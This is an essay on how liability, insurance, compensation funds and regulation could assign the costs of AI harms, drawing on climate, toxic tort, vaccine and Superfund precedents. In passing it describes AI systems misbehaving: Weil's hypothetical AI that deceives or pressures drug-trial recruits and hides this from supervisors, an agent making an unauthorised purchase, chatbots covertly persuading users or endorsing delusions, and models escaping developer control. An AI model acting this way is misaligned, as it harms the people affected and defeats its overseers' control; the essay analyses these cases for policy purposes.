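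On 31 August 2026 a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, ruled that New York could not enforce its climate superfund law. She sided with 22 Republican state attorneys general and industry groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New York cannot enforce law demanding companies pay climate change superfund*. She found that the Clean Air Act and the federal government's authority over foreign affairs both override the state's law, according to a US Justice Department summary cited by Jones (2026) in *Climate Superfund Ruling Tests State Laws*. The dispute may continue, as Drugmand (2026) notes in *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*, and a Supreme Court decision in favour of Boulder could help New York. Brown (2026), in *Judge blocks NY 'climate Superfund' law in closely watched case*, thinks other states may hesitate to pass similar laws. Opponents have also sued over Vermont's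 law.

The formula therefore dealt with causation, but the law failed because a state had passed it. Congress could adopt the same formula without that problem.

### What AI lacks

All these claims, including the ones that failed, rely on the fact that carbon dioxide mixes into the atmosphere, so a tonne from Chevron warms the planet as much as a tonne from RWE. Companies' contributions can therefore be measured in a common unit. Carbon dioxide is also more uniform than the hormone DES, the product for which courts invented market-share liability. Nobody has found an equivalent unit for AI. Hours of use would not work, for example, because an hour with a chatbot might help one person write a letter and deepen another's delusion.

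There is also no public inventory of AI use. Oil companies publish production figures for regulators and investors, so outsiders can reconstruct most of their emissions back to the early twentieth century. AI developers occasionally publish total users or messages, but they don't regularly publish how much each model is used for each purpose. Even regular counts would miss the use of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

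The climate model is the hardest part of climate attribution to replace when tracing AI harms. Physicists can calculate how warm the world would have been without Chevron's emissions, but no equations describe how lonely, well informed or employed people would have been without a particular chatbot.

The effects of AI can be easier to trace than those of emissions because a company can randomly give half its users a different chatbot, an experiment that is impossible with the atmosphere. The experiment by Velez and colleagues used random assignment to estimate the effect of covert persuasion without a model of how people form opinions. This method works less well when users affect everyone else. If chatbots changed how a whole country argued about politics, the change would affect the comparison group too. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, which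 gives researchers a rare chance to compare countries, but the block was too short to reveal a slow harm.

The objection about Chevron's competitors is also more serious for AI. Suppose two companies each serve 25 million people, and both companies' assistants slightly favour the same proposed law, together adding half a million supporters. If one assistant disappeared and its users went without, the law would lose 250,000 supporters, but if they switched to the other assistant, the law would lose none. Either company could therefore say that it had made no difference, although together they changed half a million minds. A court could follow the climate scientists and assume that nobody would have switched, but this would be less realistic for chatbots than for oil wells, because users can switch chatbots in a few minutes.

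Some AI harms do not divide into shares. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI agents that broke a bank, the leave-one-out formula gives each agent a share of zero, so the shares account for none of the harm. Heat damage is easier to divide because every extra tonne of carbon makes it slightly worse.

### Could compute or usage replace tonnes of carbon?

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, is the obvious candidate for a unit for measuring contributions. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Regulators could use these notifications to build a partial inventory of compute.

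But training compute measures how much went into a model, not how much harm it does. A company might spend an enormous amount training a model that helps chemists and harms nobody, while a small firm cheaply adapts an existing model into a companion app that harms lonely teenagers. A formula based on training compute would make the first company pay almost everything. The figure also stays the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million do. And as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so the same amount of compute would represent a different level of capability from one year to the next.

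Usage records come closer to measuring exposure. They could show how many hours people used each version of a model and, if users agreed, what they used it for. They would still omit users' states of mind, what businesses built on the model, and all use of downloaded copies. Most importantly, they would not show how much harm an hour of use does.

Randomised trials could supply that missing number for some harms. Suppose people use one version of a chatbot for 100 million hours, and a trial finds that it causes two extra cases of depression per million hours. People use a later version for 300 million hours, and it causes half an extra case per million.

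| Version | Hours of use | Extra cases per million hours | Total extra cases | Share of bill by hours | Share of bill by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 100 million | 2 | 200 | 25% | 57% |
| Later | 300 million | 0.5 | 150 | 75% | 43% |

If the two versions came from different companies, billing by hours would charge the company with the safer version three times as much as the other. Multiplying hours by the measured harm per hour would correct this, and would be a reasonable equivalent of what Callahan and Mankin did for heat. This method would work best for harms that appear within a few months, before the company replaces the version that researchers are testing.

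## Can companies be made to pay before the harm appears?

Multiplying hours of use by measured harm might produce a fair bill for a chatbot company, but only after enough people had fallen ill to measure the harm. By then the company might be bankrupt. A court or legislature can try to make a company pay sooner by requiring it to fund check-ups for people who are still healthy, pay for a disaster that nearly happened, or buy insurance against future claims.

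### Check-ups for people who are not yet ill

Jackson Township in New Jersey opened a landfill in 1972 and failed to control what went into it. Chemicals seeped into the groundwater, and in 1978 the board of health told nearby residents to stop drinking from their wells. Experts identified twelve chemicals in the water, four of which were known to cause cancer. The 339 residents who sued did not seek damages for any existing illness, but a jury awarded them $8.2 million for yearly medical examinations, about $24,000 each.

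In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld this award but refused to compensate the residents for the increased risk of cancer itself. The residents' toxicologist couldn't quantify that risk, so jurors would have had to set a price on diseases that might never develop. The examinations had a known price, and the residents needed them because of the pollution. The court borrowed an analogy from an earlier case about a plane crash. If a motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks down a pedestrian, and doctors order tests for a head injury, the motorcyclist should pay for the tests even if they find nothing.

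Under *Ayers*, experts must show that monitoring is reasonable and necessary. The court considers how much people were exposed, how toxic the substance is, how serious the possible diseases are, how much the exposure raises the risk, and whether early diagnosis helps. The risk does not have to double, and the judges thought check-ups could be appropriate even if the residents' chance of cancer was only slightly above the national average.

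They also considered deterrence, because people can bring a claim for check-ups long before they could bring one for cancer, while evidence of the exposure is still fresh.

Ten years later, a similar claim failed. Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter, had worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day for three years. One of his experts thought this had added 1 to 5 per cent to his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease, and another thought 1 to 3 per cent. He was still healthy, and he asked for $950 a year for 36 years of check-ups, $34,200 in total.

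In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Buckley's claim for the cost of medical monitoring. Justice Stephen Breyer noted that tens of millions of Americans might have had exposures that would justify some monitoring. Doctors might disagree about which tests went beyond normal care, and Buckley's own expert accepted that the American Cancer Society already recommended regular colon screening. An employer or health insurer might already be paying for some tests. Breyer also feared that large payments to healthy people would leave less money for people injured by asbestos, who had recently settled with one group of manufacturers for about $12,500 on average.

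The ruling is limited to a federal statute on railway workers' injuries, and it rejects only an unrestricted right to a lump sum. The justices left open a more limited remedy, such as a court-supervised fund that pays for each test when someone has it. The New Jersey judges had recommended such a fund for future cases.

State courts remain divided over medical monitoring claims. *Bridging the Gap*, a Georgetown law article, counts 28 states whose courts reject them and 13, plus the District of Columbia, whose courts accept them in some form. Recent rulings have tended to go against claimants. New Hampshire's highest court refused to allow such claims without a present physical injury (NHPR, *NH Supreme Court rules against medical monitoring for people exposed to toxins*, 2023), and the law firm Dechert (2025) reports a similar decision by a Colorado appeals court. Vermont's legislature, by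 contrast, created a statutory right to monitoring (Jenner & Block, *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring*).

### What monitoring would mean for chatbot users

Heavy chatbot users could satisfy some of the *Ayers* conditions. Chat logs record their exposure, and psychosis and severe depression are serious illnesses. Doctors also generally get better results when they treat psychosis early. The increase in risk would be the hardest condition to meet, because existing studies show so little. It would again be difficult to identify tests beyond routine care, since official American guidelines already recommend that doctors screen all adults for depression.

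False alarms would be common too. Suppose a court ordered yearly checks for one million heavy users, of whom 1,000 were developing psychosis. If the check detected 90 per cent of those cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else, only 900 of the nearly 51,000 people flagged would be developing psychosis. Some healthy people might then receive a frightening diagnosis or drugs they did not need.

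Court-ordered monitoring could still change a company's financial incentives. In the earlier example, a 30 per cent chance of paying $1 billion in 20 years was worth $45 million today at a 10 per cent discount rate. If a court ordered the company to monitor 200,000 users at $150 each a year, starting next year, that would cost $30 million a year, or about $255 million in today's money over 20 years. Even a one-in-five chance of such an order would have an expected cost of about $51 million, more than that of the distant damages.

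Unfortunately, the amount a company pays for monitoring would depend on the price of the test rather than the size of the harm. It could owe a large sum for a mild condition with an expensive test, but nothing for a terrible illness with no test. For chatbots, the better reason to order check-ups may be that they could support research, as the claim for check-ups did in the case against DuPont.

### Charging for a near miss

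Some possible AI disasters would be too large for any company to pay for afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for such risks when a smaller, related accident happens.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages to each participant's award.

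That example leaves out the chance that the smaller accident never happens, in which case the company pays nothing. Suppose a system carries a 0.01 per cent chance of a $10 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $1 billion. If the related smaller accident has a 5 per cent chance of happening, then:

extra damages = expected catastrophic loss / chance of the smaller accident = $1 billion / 0.05 = $20 billion

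A company facing a 5 per cent chance of paying $20 billion expects to pay $1 billion, which is the right amount. Weil's formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the same answer if the divisor is the harm that smaller accidents were expected to cause. But he also suggests that courts could instead estimate the harm the system has actually done. This would reduce the extra damages from $20 billion to $1 billion and the company's expected payment to $50 million, a twentieth of what the theory requires.

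The formula also depends on how much the same precautions reduce both risks. If a safeguard that halves the chance of the smaller accident also halves the chance of the catastrophe, Weil assigns the accident a value of 1. If it reduces the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, the value is 0.2. In the simplest version, a court would multiply the $20 billion by this value, giving $20 billion in the first case and $4 billion in the second. Weil instead compares each accident's value with the average for all the accidents the system might cause. This keeps the expected total at $1 billion, with more of it coming from the accidents most closely related to the catastrophe.

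### Harms without a warning

A slow harm may have no near miss. The student who confides in a chatbot for six years might never have a crisis that a jury could treat as a warning. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil replies that the scheme can work without a single accident, but only if developers expect that one will probably come before the catastrophe. He concedes that if they expect no warning, the threat of liability won't restrain them and other policies will be necessary.

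Sudden deaths among chatbot users might serve as the warning for slower injuries, if the same design caused both. In the earlier example, only 50 of 1,000 injured people sued. If each injury cost $1 million and all 50 won, extra damages of $19 million in each case would cover the other 950 injuries. But jurors would first need evidence that those injuries existed and had the same cause, and victims of slow harms cannot supply it.

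### Disputed numbers and hidden accidents

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If one expert told the jury the chance was 0.01 per cent and another said 0.0001 per cent, the award in the example could be $20 billion or $200 million. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a particular system failed. Independent evaluators could test whether the system could have caused a catastrophe and how likely it was to try. Jurors would then ask what a reasonable developer should have believed when it released the system.

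The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting jurors' discretion with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. The more items an accident matched, the higher the damages would be. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and doubts it would remove much discretion, since many items on the list are matters of degree. He thinks it is acceptable for juries to be inaccurate in single cases as long as they are right on average.

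That would be true if companies could always pay. Suppose half of all juries would award $200 million and the other half $39.8 billion. The average is $20 billion, as it should be, but a company with $5 billion would pay only $2.6 billion on average. It would save money when the award was too low, and it could not pay in full when the award was too high.

A company might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil calls this a failure he worries about. His formula is meant to discourage it, because the extra damages rise as the smaller accident becomes rarer. But this, too, works only for a company that can pay:

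| Chance of the smaller accident | Extra damages if it happens | Expected payment, unlimited funds | Expected payment, $5 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $250 million |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| None | None | $0 | $0 |

The catastrophic risk is the same in every row. A company with $5 billion would save $200 million by cutting the chance of the smaller accident from 5 to 1 per cent, without making the public any safer from the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that even a company with unlimited funds would avoid paying if it could eliminate the smaller accident. His scheme is meant for companies that can't pay for a catastrophe, but in this example such companies couldn't pay for the smaller accident either.

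### The constitutional limits

American law normally allows punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct, and the Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a Utah award of $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had handled a claim in bad faith. The couple who sued had been awarded $1 million in compensation, and the Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident in the example caused $10 million of harm, $20 billion would be 2,000 times the compensation.

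*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Jurors can consider harm that might have happened, but only to the claimant. The patients in Weil's drug trial could therefore point to what the AI system might have done to them, but not to what it might have done to everyone else.

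Weil accepts that courts are unlikely to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness on their own. He would prefer a legislature to change it, and thinks a statute could also ease the constitutional problem because companies would know in advance what they might owe. That would help provide the fair notice that *State Farm* requires, but it would not resolve the objection in *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to make the payment a fine owed to the state, although the Constitution prohibits excessive fines too.

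### What happened when Texas required bonds

Near-miss damages still depend on an accident and a successful lawsuit. A bond or insurance policy costs the company money from the start.

When an oil well runs dry, someone has to plug it, or it may leak into the groundwater. A small producer can sell the oil, go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require bonds from producers, many of whom had previously been able to pay a small fee instead. The bond was $25,000 for a producer with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells and $250,000 for 100 or more. Producers could buy these bonds from insurers for a yearly charge. If a producer abandoned its wells, the insurer had to pay the state up to the value of the bond, so it had good reason to refuse firms that looked likely to disappear, or to charge them more.

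In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas changed its bond requirements for drillers. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. These results are encouraging, especially because the bonds were small. A firm with ten wells posted $2,500 per well, and one with 1,000 wells posted only $250 per well. The study is also better evidence than most research on liability, because Texas changed what firms had to pay in advance rather than what they might owe later.

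A bond could similarly keep out companion-app makers that have little to lose. But while a state inspector can check whether a producer has plugged a well and find out what plugging costs, nobody can inspect a closed app and certify that its former users will stay healthy. If the state returned the bond two years after the app closed, the money would be gone before many slow illnesses appeared.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a different instrument with a similar name, the catastrophe bond. Investors put up money and receive yearly payments, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Weil estimate that five leading developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They describe this as a starting point, and it would pay for at most 0.005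 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. The bonds also need a clear trigger, such as a court award or a measurable event, and a gradual rise in depression has no obvious date on which investors should lose their money.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. An insurer can correct this by charging safer customers less. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $2 million a year and reduces expected claims by $5 million a year. If the insurer lowers the yearly premium by $5 million, the company will buy the safeguard. If the premium depends only on revenue, the company won't buy it, although it might have done so without insurance.

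Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurance against cyberattacks has mostly worked in the second way. Insurers assessed companies with long questionnaires that often missed how well their defences were set up, and generally based premiums on revenue or industry. They had little data on attacks, because most companies did not have to report them and preferred to keep them quiet. Attackers also changed their methods. When a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

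Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers often did not know which precautions worked either. Lawyers supplied by insurers after an attack sometimes kept details of the failed safeguards out of the record, because claimants might use those details in court. This reduced the risk of liability but not of another attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI, except for visible and frequent accidents such as crashes of self-driving cars.

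Some of the most optimistic replies come from people in the insurance business. Trout (2026) works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps to provide AI insurance, though he did his research before joining and without its money. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, he argues that cyber insurers have improved and now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second login step. He also argues that an insurer can test an AI system cheaply before anything goes wrong, which is hardly possible with a nuclear reactor. Even a crude premium that rises with the number of users, he thinks, would make a company think harder about rapid growth.

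Trout's best example is nuclear power. He reports that by the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government estimate was 1 in 20,000. This shows that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data. But a reactor accident is sudden and everyone knows whose reactor it was, so an insurer that gets the price wrong will eventually find out. It may not find out if the harm is an illness that nobody connects to a chatbot.

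Developers are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because they gain little from insuring losses that would bankrupt them anyway. Weil (2026) therefore proposes making insurance compulsory in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed safety auditors, but Weil objects that developers would choose lenient ones. An insurer has a better reason to be strict, because it loses money if it misjudges the danger. Under compulsory insurance, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

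Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, since those would bankrupt the insurer too. He put the upper limit of existing policies at around $10 billion in the AXRP interview, which is half the extra damages in the near-miss example. Trout's preferred solution in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally one that the AI companies own together. This insurer would have a reason to watch every member closely, although its members would also be its owners.

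Strict liability could also make customers pay twice for insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If AI companies had to insure the same injuries, they would pass the cost on through higher prices. Customers could end up worse off unless strict liability made AI considerably safer.

### Policies that end before the illness begins

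Even a careful insurer has little reason to study an illness that may appear after its policy has ended. Whether it must pay for that illness depends on the policy's wording.

An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happen during its term, even if the victim sues decades later. American manufacturers had many such policies when workers were inhaling asbestos, so insurers were still paying in the 1980s for policies they had sold in the 1950s. In the mid-1980s, the industry introduced a "claims-made" version of its standard liability policy, which covers only claims that arrive during its term. These policies are easier to price because the insurer knows within a year or so roughly what it will owe.

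Suppose the student uses a chatbot from 2027 to 2033, falls ill and sues in 2035. Under occurrence policies, the insurers that covered the company in the years the chatbot injured her would have to pay, though they might dispute when a gradual injury happened. Under claims-made policies, only a policy in force in 2035 could cover her claim. If the company closed in 2034 and stopped paying premiums, there may be no such policy. A company can buy extra time for late claims, but a failing one has little reason to.

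The insurer can also stop covering a harm just as the danger becomes known. If a study in 2034 linked the chatbot to depression, the insurer could exclude depression from the next yearly policy, before most victims had sued. It would have collected premiums throughout the years of exposure but might pay for almost none of the illness. Weil sees yearly policies as an advantage because insurers can reassess a developer whenever its technology changes. That is sensible for cyberattacks, but when an illness develops slowly, it lets the insurer drop coverage after people have already been harmed.

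Some policies already exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover even for their existing lawsuits. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more confident that the market will fill such gaps, as it has for other new kinds of liability. It may well do so for sudden injuries, but a company could then satisfy a law that merely required "insurance" with a policy that doesn't cover injuries that appear slowly.

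A legislature could require each year's premium to cover injuries from that year's use that appear within the next 25 years, even if the company closed. Insurers would then have a reason to pay for long studies and to charge more for designs that looked risky. They would also have to set aside money for decades against an illness whose frequency nobody knows, so some might refuse to insure chatbots. If insurance were compulsory, a company that could not find an insurer would have to keep its product off the market, even if the product was harmless.

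## When do compensation funds and advance rules work better than lawsuits?

In the early 1980s, parents who believed that the whooping cough vaccine had injured their children sued its manufacturers, and several companies stopped making it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Since 1988 the program has paid injured people whether or not anyone was careless, and many have not had to prove what made them ill.

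### Proof by table

The money comes from a federal tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease that the vaccine prevents. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks federal rules, puts the fund's balance at about $4.6 billion. People file petitions against the government rather than the manufacturer, and court officials called special masters decide them. The Vaccine Injury Table lists certain injuries and the period in which their first symptoms must appear. These are three of its entries:

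| Vaccine | Injury | First symptoms after the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tetanus | Severe allergic reaction | Within 4 hours |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Brain damage or inflammation | 5 to 15 days |
| Seasonal flu | Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder | 3 to 42 days |

If a petitioner's illness matches an entry, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can rebut the presumption only by proving another cause.

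The short periods limit how many cases match by coincidence. Guillain-Barré syndrome affects one or two people in 100,000 each year, so only one or two in a million would develop it by chance in any 40 days. American health officials estimate that flu vaccine adds one or two cases per million doses. So perhaps half the people who match that entry would have fallen ill without the vaccine, but there are so few cases that the fund can afford to pay everyone.

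By August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions with the programme, according to HRSA (2026), the federal agency that runs it. Of the 26,670 petitions decided, 13,310 succeeded. Payments total about $5.6 billion, or roughly $420,000 per successful petition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive about 85 per cent of the money the programme spends, compared with about half in ordinary tort cases.

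### Injuries outside the table

A petitioner must prove that the vaccine caused the injury if the injury is not on the table or the symptoms began outside the listed period, as PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List* explains. A 2005 appeals court ruling made proving causation easier than in most toxic tort cases. Petitioners need a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, but not published studies.

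Even so, these cases can be long and bitter. In 1995 the government removed or narrowed several entries, so more petitioners had to argue about causation. Congress had wanted decisions within 240 days, but GAO reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Special masters rejected a set of test cases in 2009 and 2010 because the scientific evidence was against them.

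An injury table therefore spares people from proving specific causation, but only after someone has established general causation. A fund for chatbot injuries that opened tomorrow would have very few injuries to list.

The vaccine programme's deadline could also be a problem. PolicyRisk gives it as three years from the first symptom. The student was already sleeping badly at twenty-two, so her time would run out at twenty-five, about when she learned she was ill.

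A fund can be harder on claimants than a court. Covid-19 vaccines come under a separate federal scheme, which generally gives people only one year from the dose to file a claim and does not pay their lawyers. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 8,004 decisions by June 2026, of which 149, fewer than 2 per cent, found the claimant eligible for compensation.

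The vaccine tax does little to encourage safety, because a manufacturer pays the same amount per dose however many people its product injures. Manufacturers are also largely immune from lawsuits over a vaccine's design. The pressure to be careful comes mainly from the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve each vaccine before sale. The United States has no such agency for AI, so a similar fund could compensate victims while removing one of the few reasons developers have to prevent harm.

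### Superfund

In the 1940s and early 1950s, Hooker Chemical buried about 20,000 tonnes of waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It sold the land to the local school board for one dollar in 1953. By 1978 chemicals were seeping into nearby basements, and officials began moving families out. Two years later, Congress passed the hazardous-waste law known as Superfund.

Under Superfund, the owners of a contaminated site must pay for its clean-up, along with the companies that sent waste there and some of the firms that transported it. They are liable even if the dumping was careful and legal at the time. The government does not have to show whose drum leaked, and it can often charge one company the whole cost and leave it to pursue the others. Taxes on oil and chemicals paid for sites whose polluters had disappeared. Congress let the taxes lapse in 1995 and revived them in 2021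 and 2022.

Superfund removed the need to prove fault, but disputes continued. RAND estimated that insurers spent 88 per cent of their Superfund money in 1989 on lawyers and other transaction costs, largely in arguments over who should pay. Large industrial companies spent 21 per cent. Clean-up was also slow. GAO found that sites where it finished in 1996 had been on the national priority list for more than ten years on average.

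The economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in 2011 that cleaning up a Superfund site reduced birth defects among babies born within two kilometres by 20 to 25 per cent. But the Superfund law funds cleanup, not compensation for people who are already ill. Congress dropped a proposal to compensate them before it passed the law, so sick neighbours still had to sue.

Superfund requires little proof of causation because inspectors can test the soil, and cleaning it protects everyone nearby. Six years of conversations can't be cleaned up in the same way, so Superfund's money for abandoned sites is a more useful precedent for AI. A fund financed by a levy on AI developers could pay victims like the hospital attacked with an unidentified model, without anyone having to establish which developer had published it.

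### What would an AI fund need?

A compensation fund for AI harms would need to cover an injury that its staff can recognise. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests starting with narrow trials, such as a fund for unauthorised payments above some minimum made by AI agents. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on groceries without his permission. A bank statement would provide most of the evidence for such a claim.

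Depression is much harder for a fund to cover. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million heavy users and 5 per cent of them become depressed each year for various reasons. A fund that presumed causation and paid each of them $20,000 would spend $10 billion a year even if the chatbot harmed nobody. A fund might instead cover only people who enter hospital with psychosis within 30 days of chats that endorsed their delusions. That would exclude most coincidences, but such people can often sue already, because they have a transcript and were hospitalised soon after the chats.

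The levy could be small. A fund that paid 2,000 people a year $200,000 each would need $400 million annually, or $2 from each of 200 million users. But a flat charge, like the vaccine tax, costs a careful developer as much per user as a careless one. Charging more for dangerous products would fix this only if the fund could identify which products had caused the injuries. Haykel warns that if membership were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out rather than subsidise riskier competitors.

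The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a partial answer. It pays when a polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. An AI fund that did the same would help victims quickly and leave identifiable developers with a reason to be careful, but it would not improve the incentives of developers nobody could identify. Like the asbestos trusts, it would also have to save money for people whose harm had not yet appeared.

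In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) suggests that pooled compensation funds could help with cross-border AI harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to attribute, but does not propose a specific design. The nearest model in the paper is the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents. An operator's insurance covers at least the first €700 million of damage, its government at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, and many member states allow 30 years for personal injury claims.

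Tran doubts that taxpayers should support AI companies in the same way, because the companies would keep the profits while the public bore the losses. Nuclear law also directs every claim to the plant's operator, usually a large company. The AI equivalent might be a start-up that built an app on another company's model and could not pay. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident, which is difficult even for a sudden failure and harder for a gradual one.

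### Why rules and lawsuits can work better together

Shavell's 1984 model supports using regulation and liability together, because they fail in different ways. Suppose a regulator cannot tell which of two companies is more dangerous. An accident would cause $20 million of harm at one and $200 million at the other. Without precautions, each has a 20 per cent chance of an accident. A basic safeguard costs $1 million and cuts that chance to 10 per cent. An advanced safeguard costs another $3 million and cuts it to 5 per cent. For society, the basic safeguard is worth its cost at both companies, but the advanced one is worth it only at the more dangerous company.

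Now suppose that victims sue successfully after 40 per cent of accidents. Under liability alone, the dangerous company buys both safeguards, but the safer company buys neither, because the basic one costs $1 million and saves it only $800,000 in expected damages. A regulator can correct this by requiring the basic safeguard. It need not require the advanced one, since the threat of lawsuits already leads the dangerous company to buy it.

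The table adds the cost of safeguards to the harm that remains:

| Policy | Total cost if 40% of accidents lead to payment | Total cost if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $18 million | $25 million |
| Basic safeguard required, no liability | $24 million | $24 million |
| Both safeguards required, no liability | $19 million | $19 million |
| Basic safeguard required, plus liability | $17 million | $24 million |

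Shavell finds more generally that a regulator should set a lower standard when courts also hold companies liable than when it works alone. But this depends on how often accidents lead to payment. If only 10 per cent do, which is more realistic for a slow harm, the dangerous company no longer buys the advanced safeguard voluntarily. Liability then adds nothing to the basic rule, and the regulator does best to require both safeguards, even though the safer company wastes money on one of them.

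The benefit of combining rules with lawsuits also disappears if obeying the rule makes a company immune from lawsuits, because the dangerous company would then adopt only the basic safeguard. American courts usually avoid this problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that these courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. Breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, so clear rules also make lawsuits easier to win.

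### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

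New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

These laws are about disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Ramakrishnan notes that both laws also cover models that, without meaningful human oversight, do things that would be serious crimes if a person did them.

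If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 separate suicides over five years, no single incident would reach the threshold of 50. The student's depression, the one-point shift in support for a law and the translator's lost work also fall outside these definitions. So does the attack on the hospital, which cost $40 million and was carried out by people using a downloaded model.

Another California law, SB 243, is closer to the student's case. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will help show how many users are in distress, but no company has to report how its heaviest users' health changes over several years.

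### Which should do most of the work?

Weil argues for putting liability at the centre of AI policy because a company that creates a risk should bear its cost. For climate change, he thinks a tax does this better, since carbon is easy to measure but its damage is hard to trace to one emitter. He expects the reverse for AI, where risks are hard to measure in advance but harms are easier to trace. This is a good argument for liability when an AI agent empties someone's bank account. When harm is slow or spread across society, the same reasoning is an argument against liability, although a tax would need a measure of harm that does not yet exist for AI.

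Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in 2024 for giving liability a supporting role, and would probably prefer regulation if they had to choose. One reason is that a rule applies whatever a company believes, while the effect of liability depends on the company's own estimate of the danger, so the companies that most underestimate it may release their models most eagerly.

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because "highly dangerous capabilities haven't yet emerged". By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging and called advance regulation "urgently required". Because liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, he wants the law to make them investigate, and to let officials or independent experts check their work before anyone is hurt.

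Ball would give much of this work to private regulators. A government commission would license several of them, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that passed its yearly audits would be immune from tort claims over users' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI developers with telephone companies, which do not have to compensate everyone defrauded over the phone. He also fears that one bad ruling by a judge or jury with no expertise in AI could set back the whole American industry.

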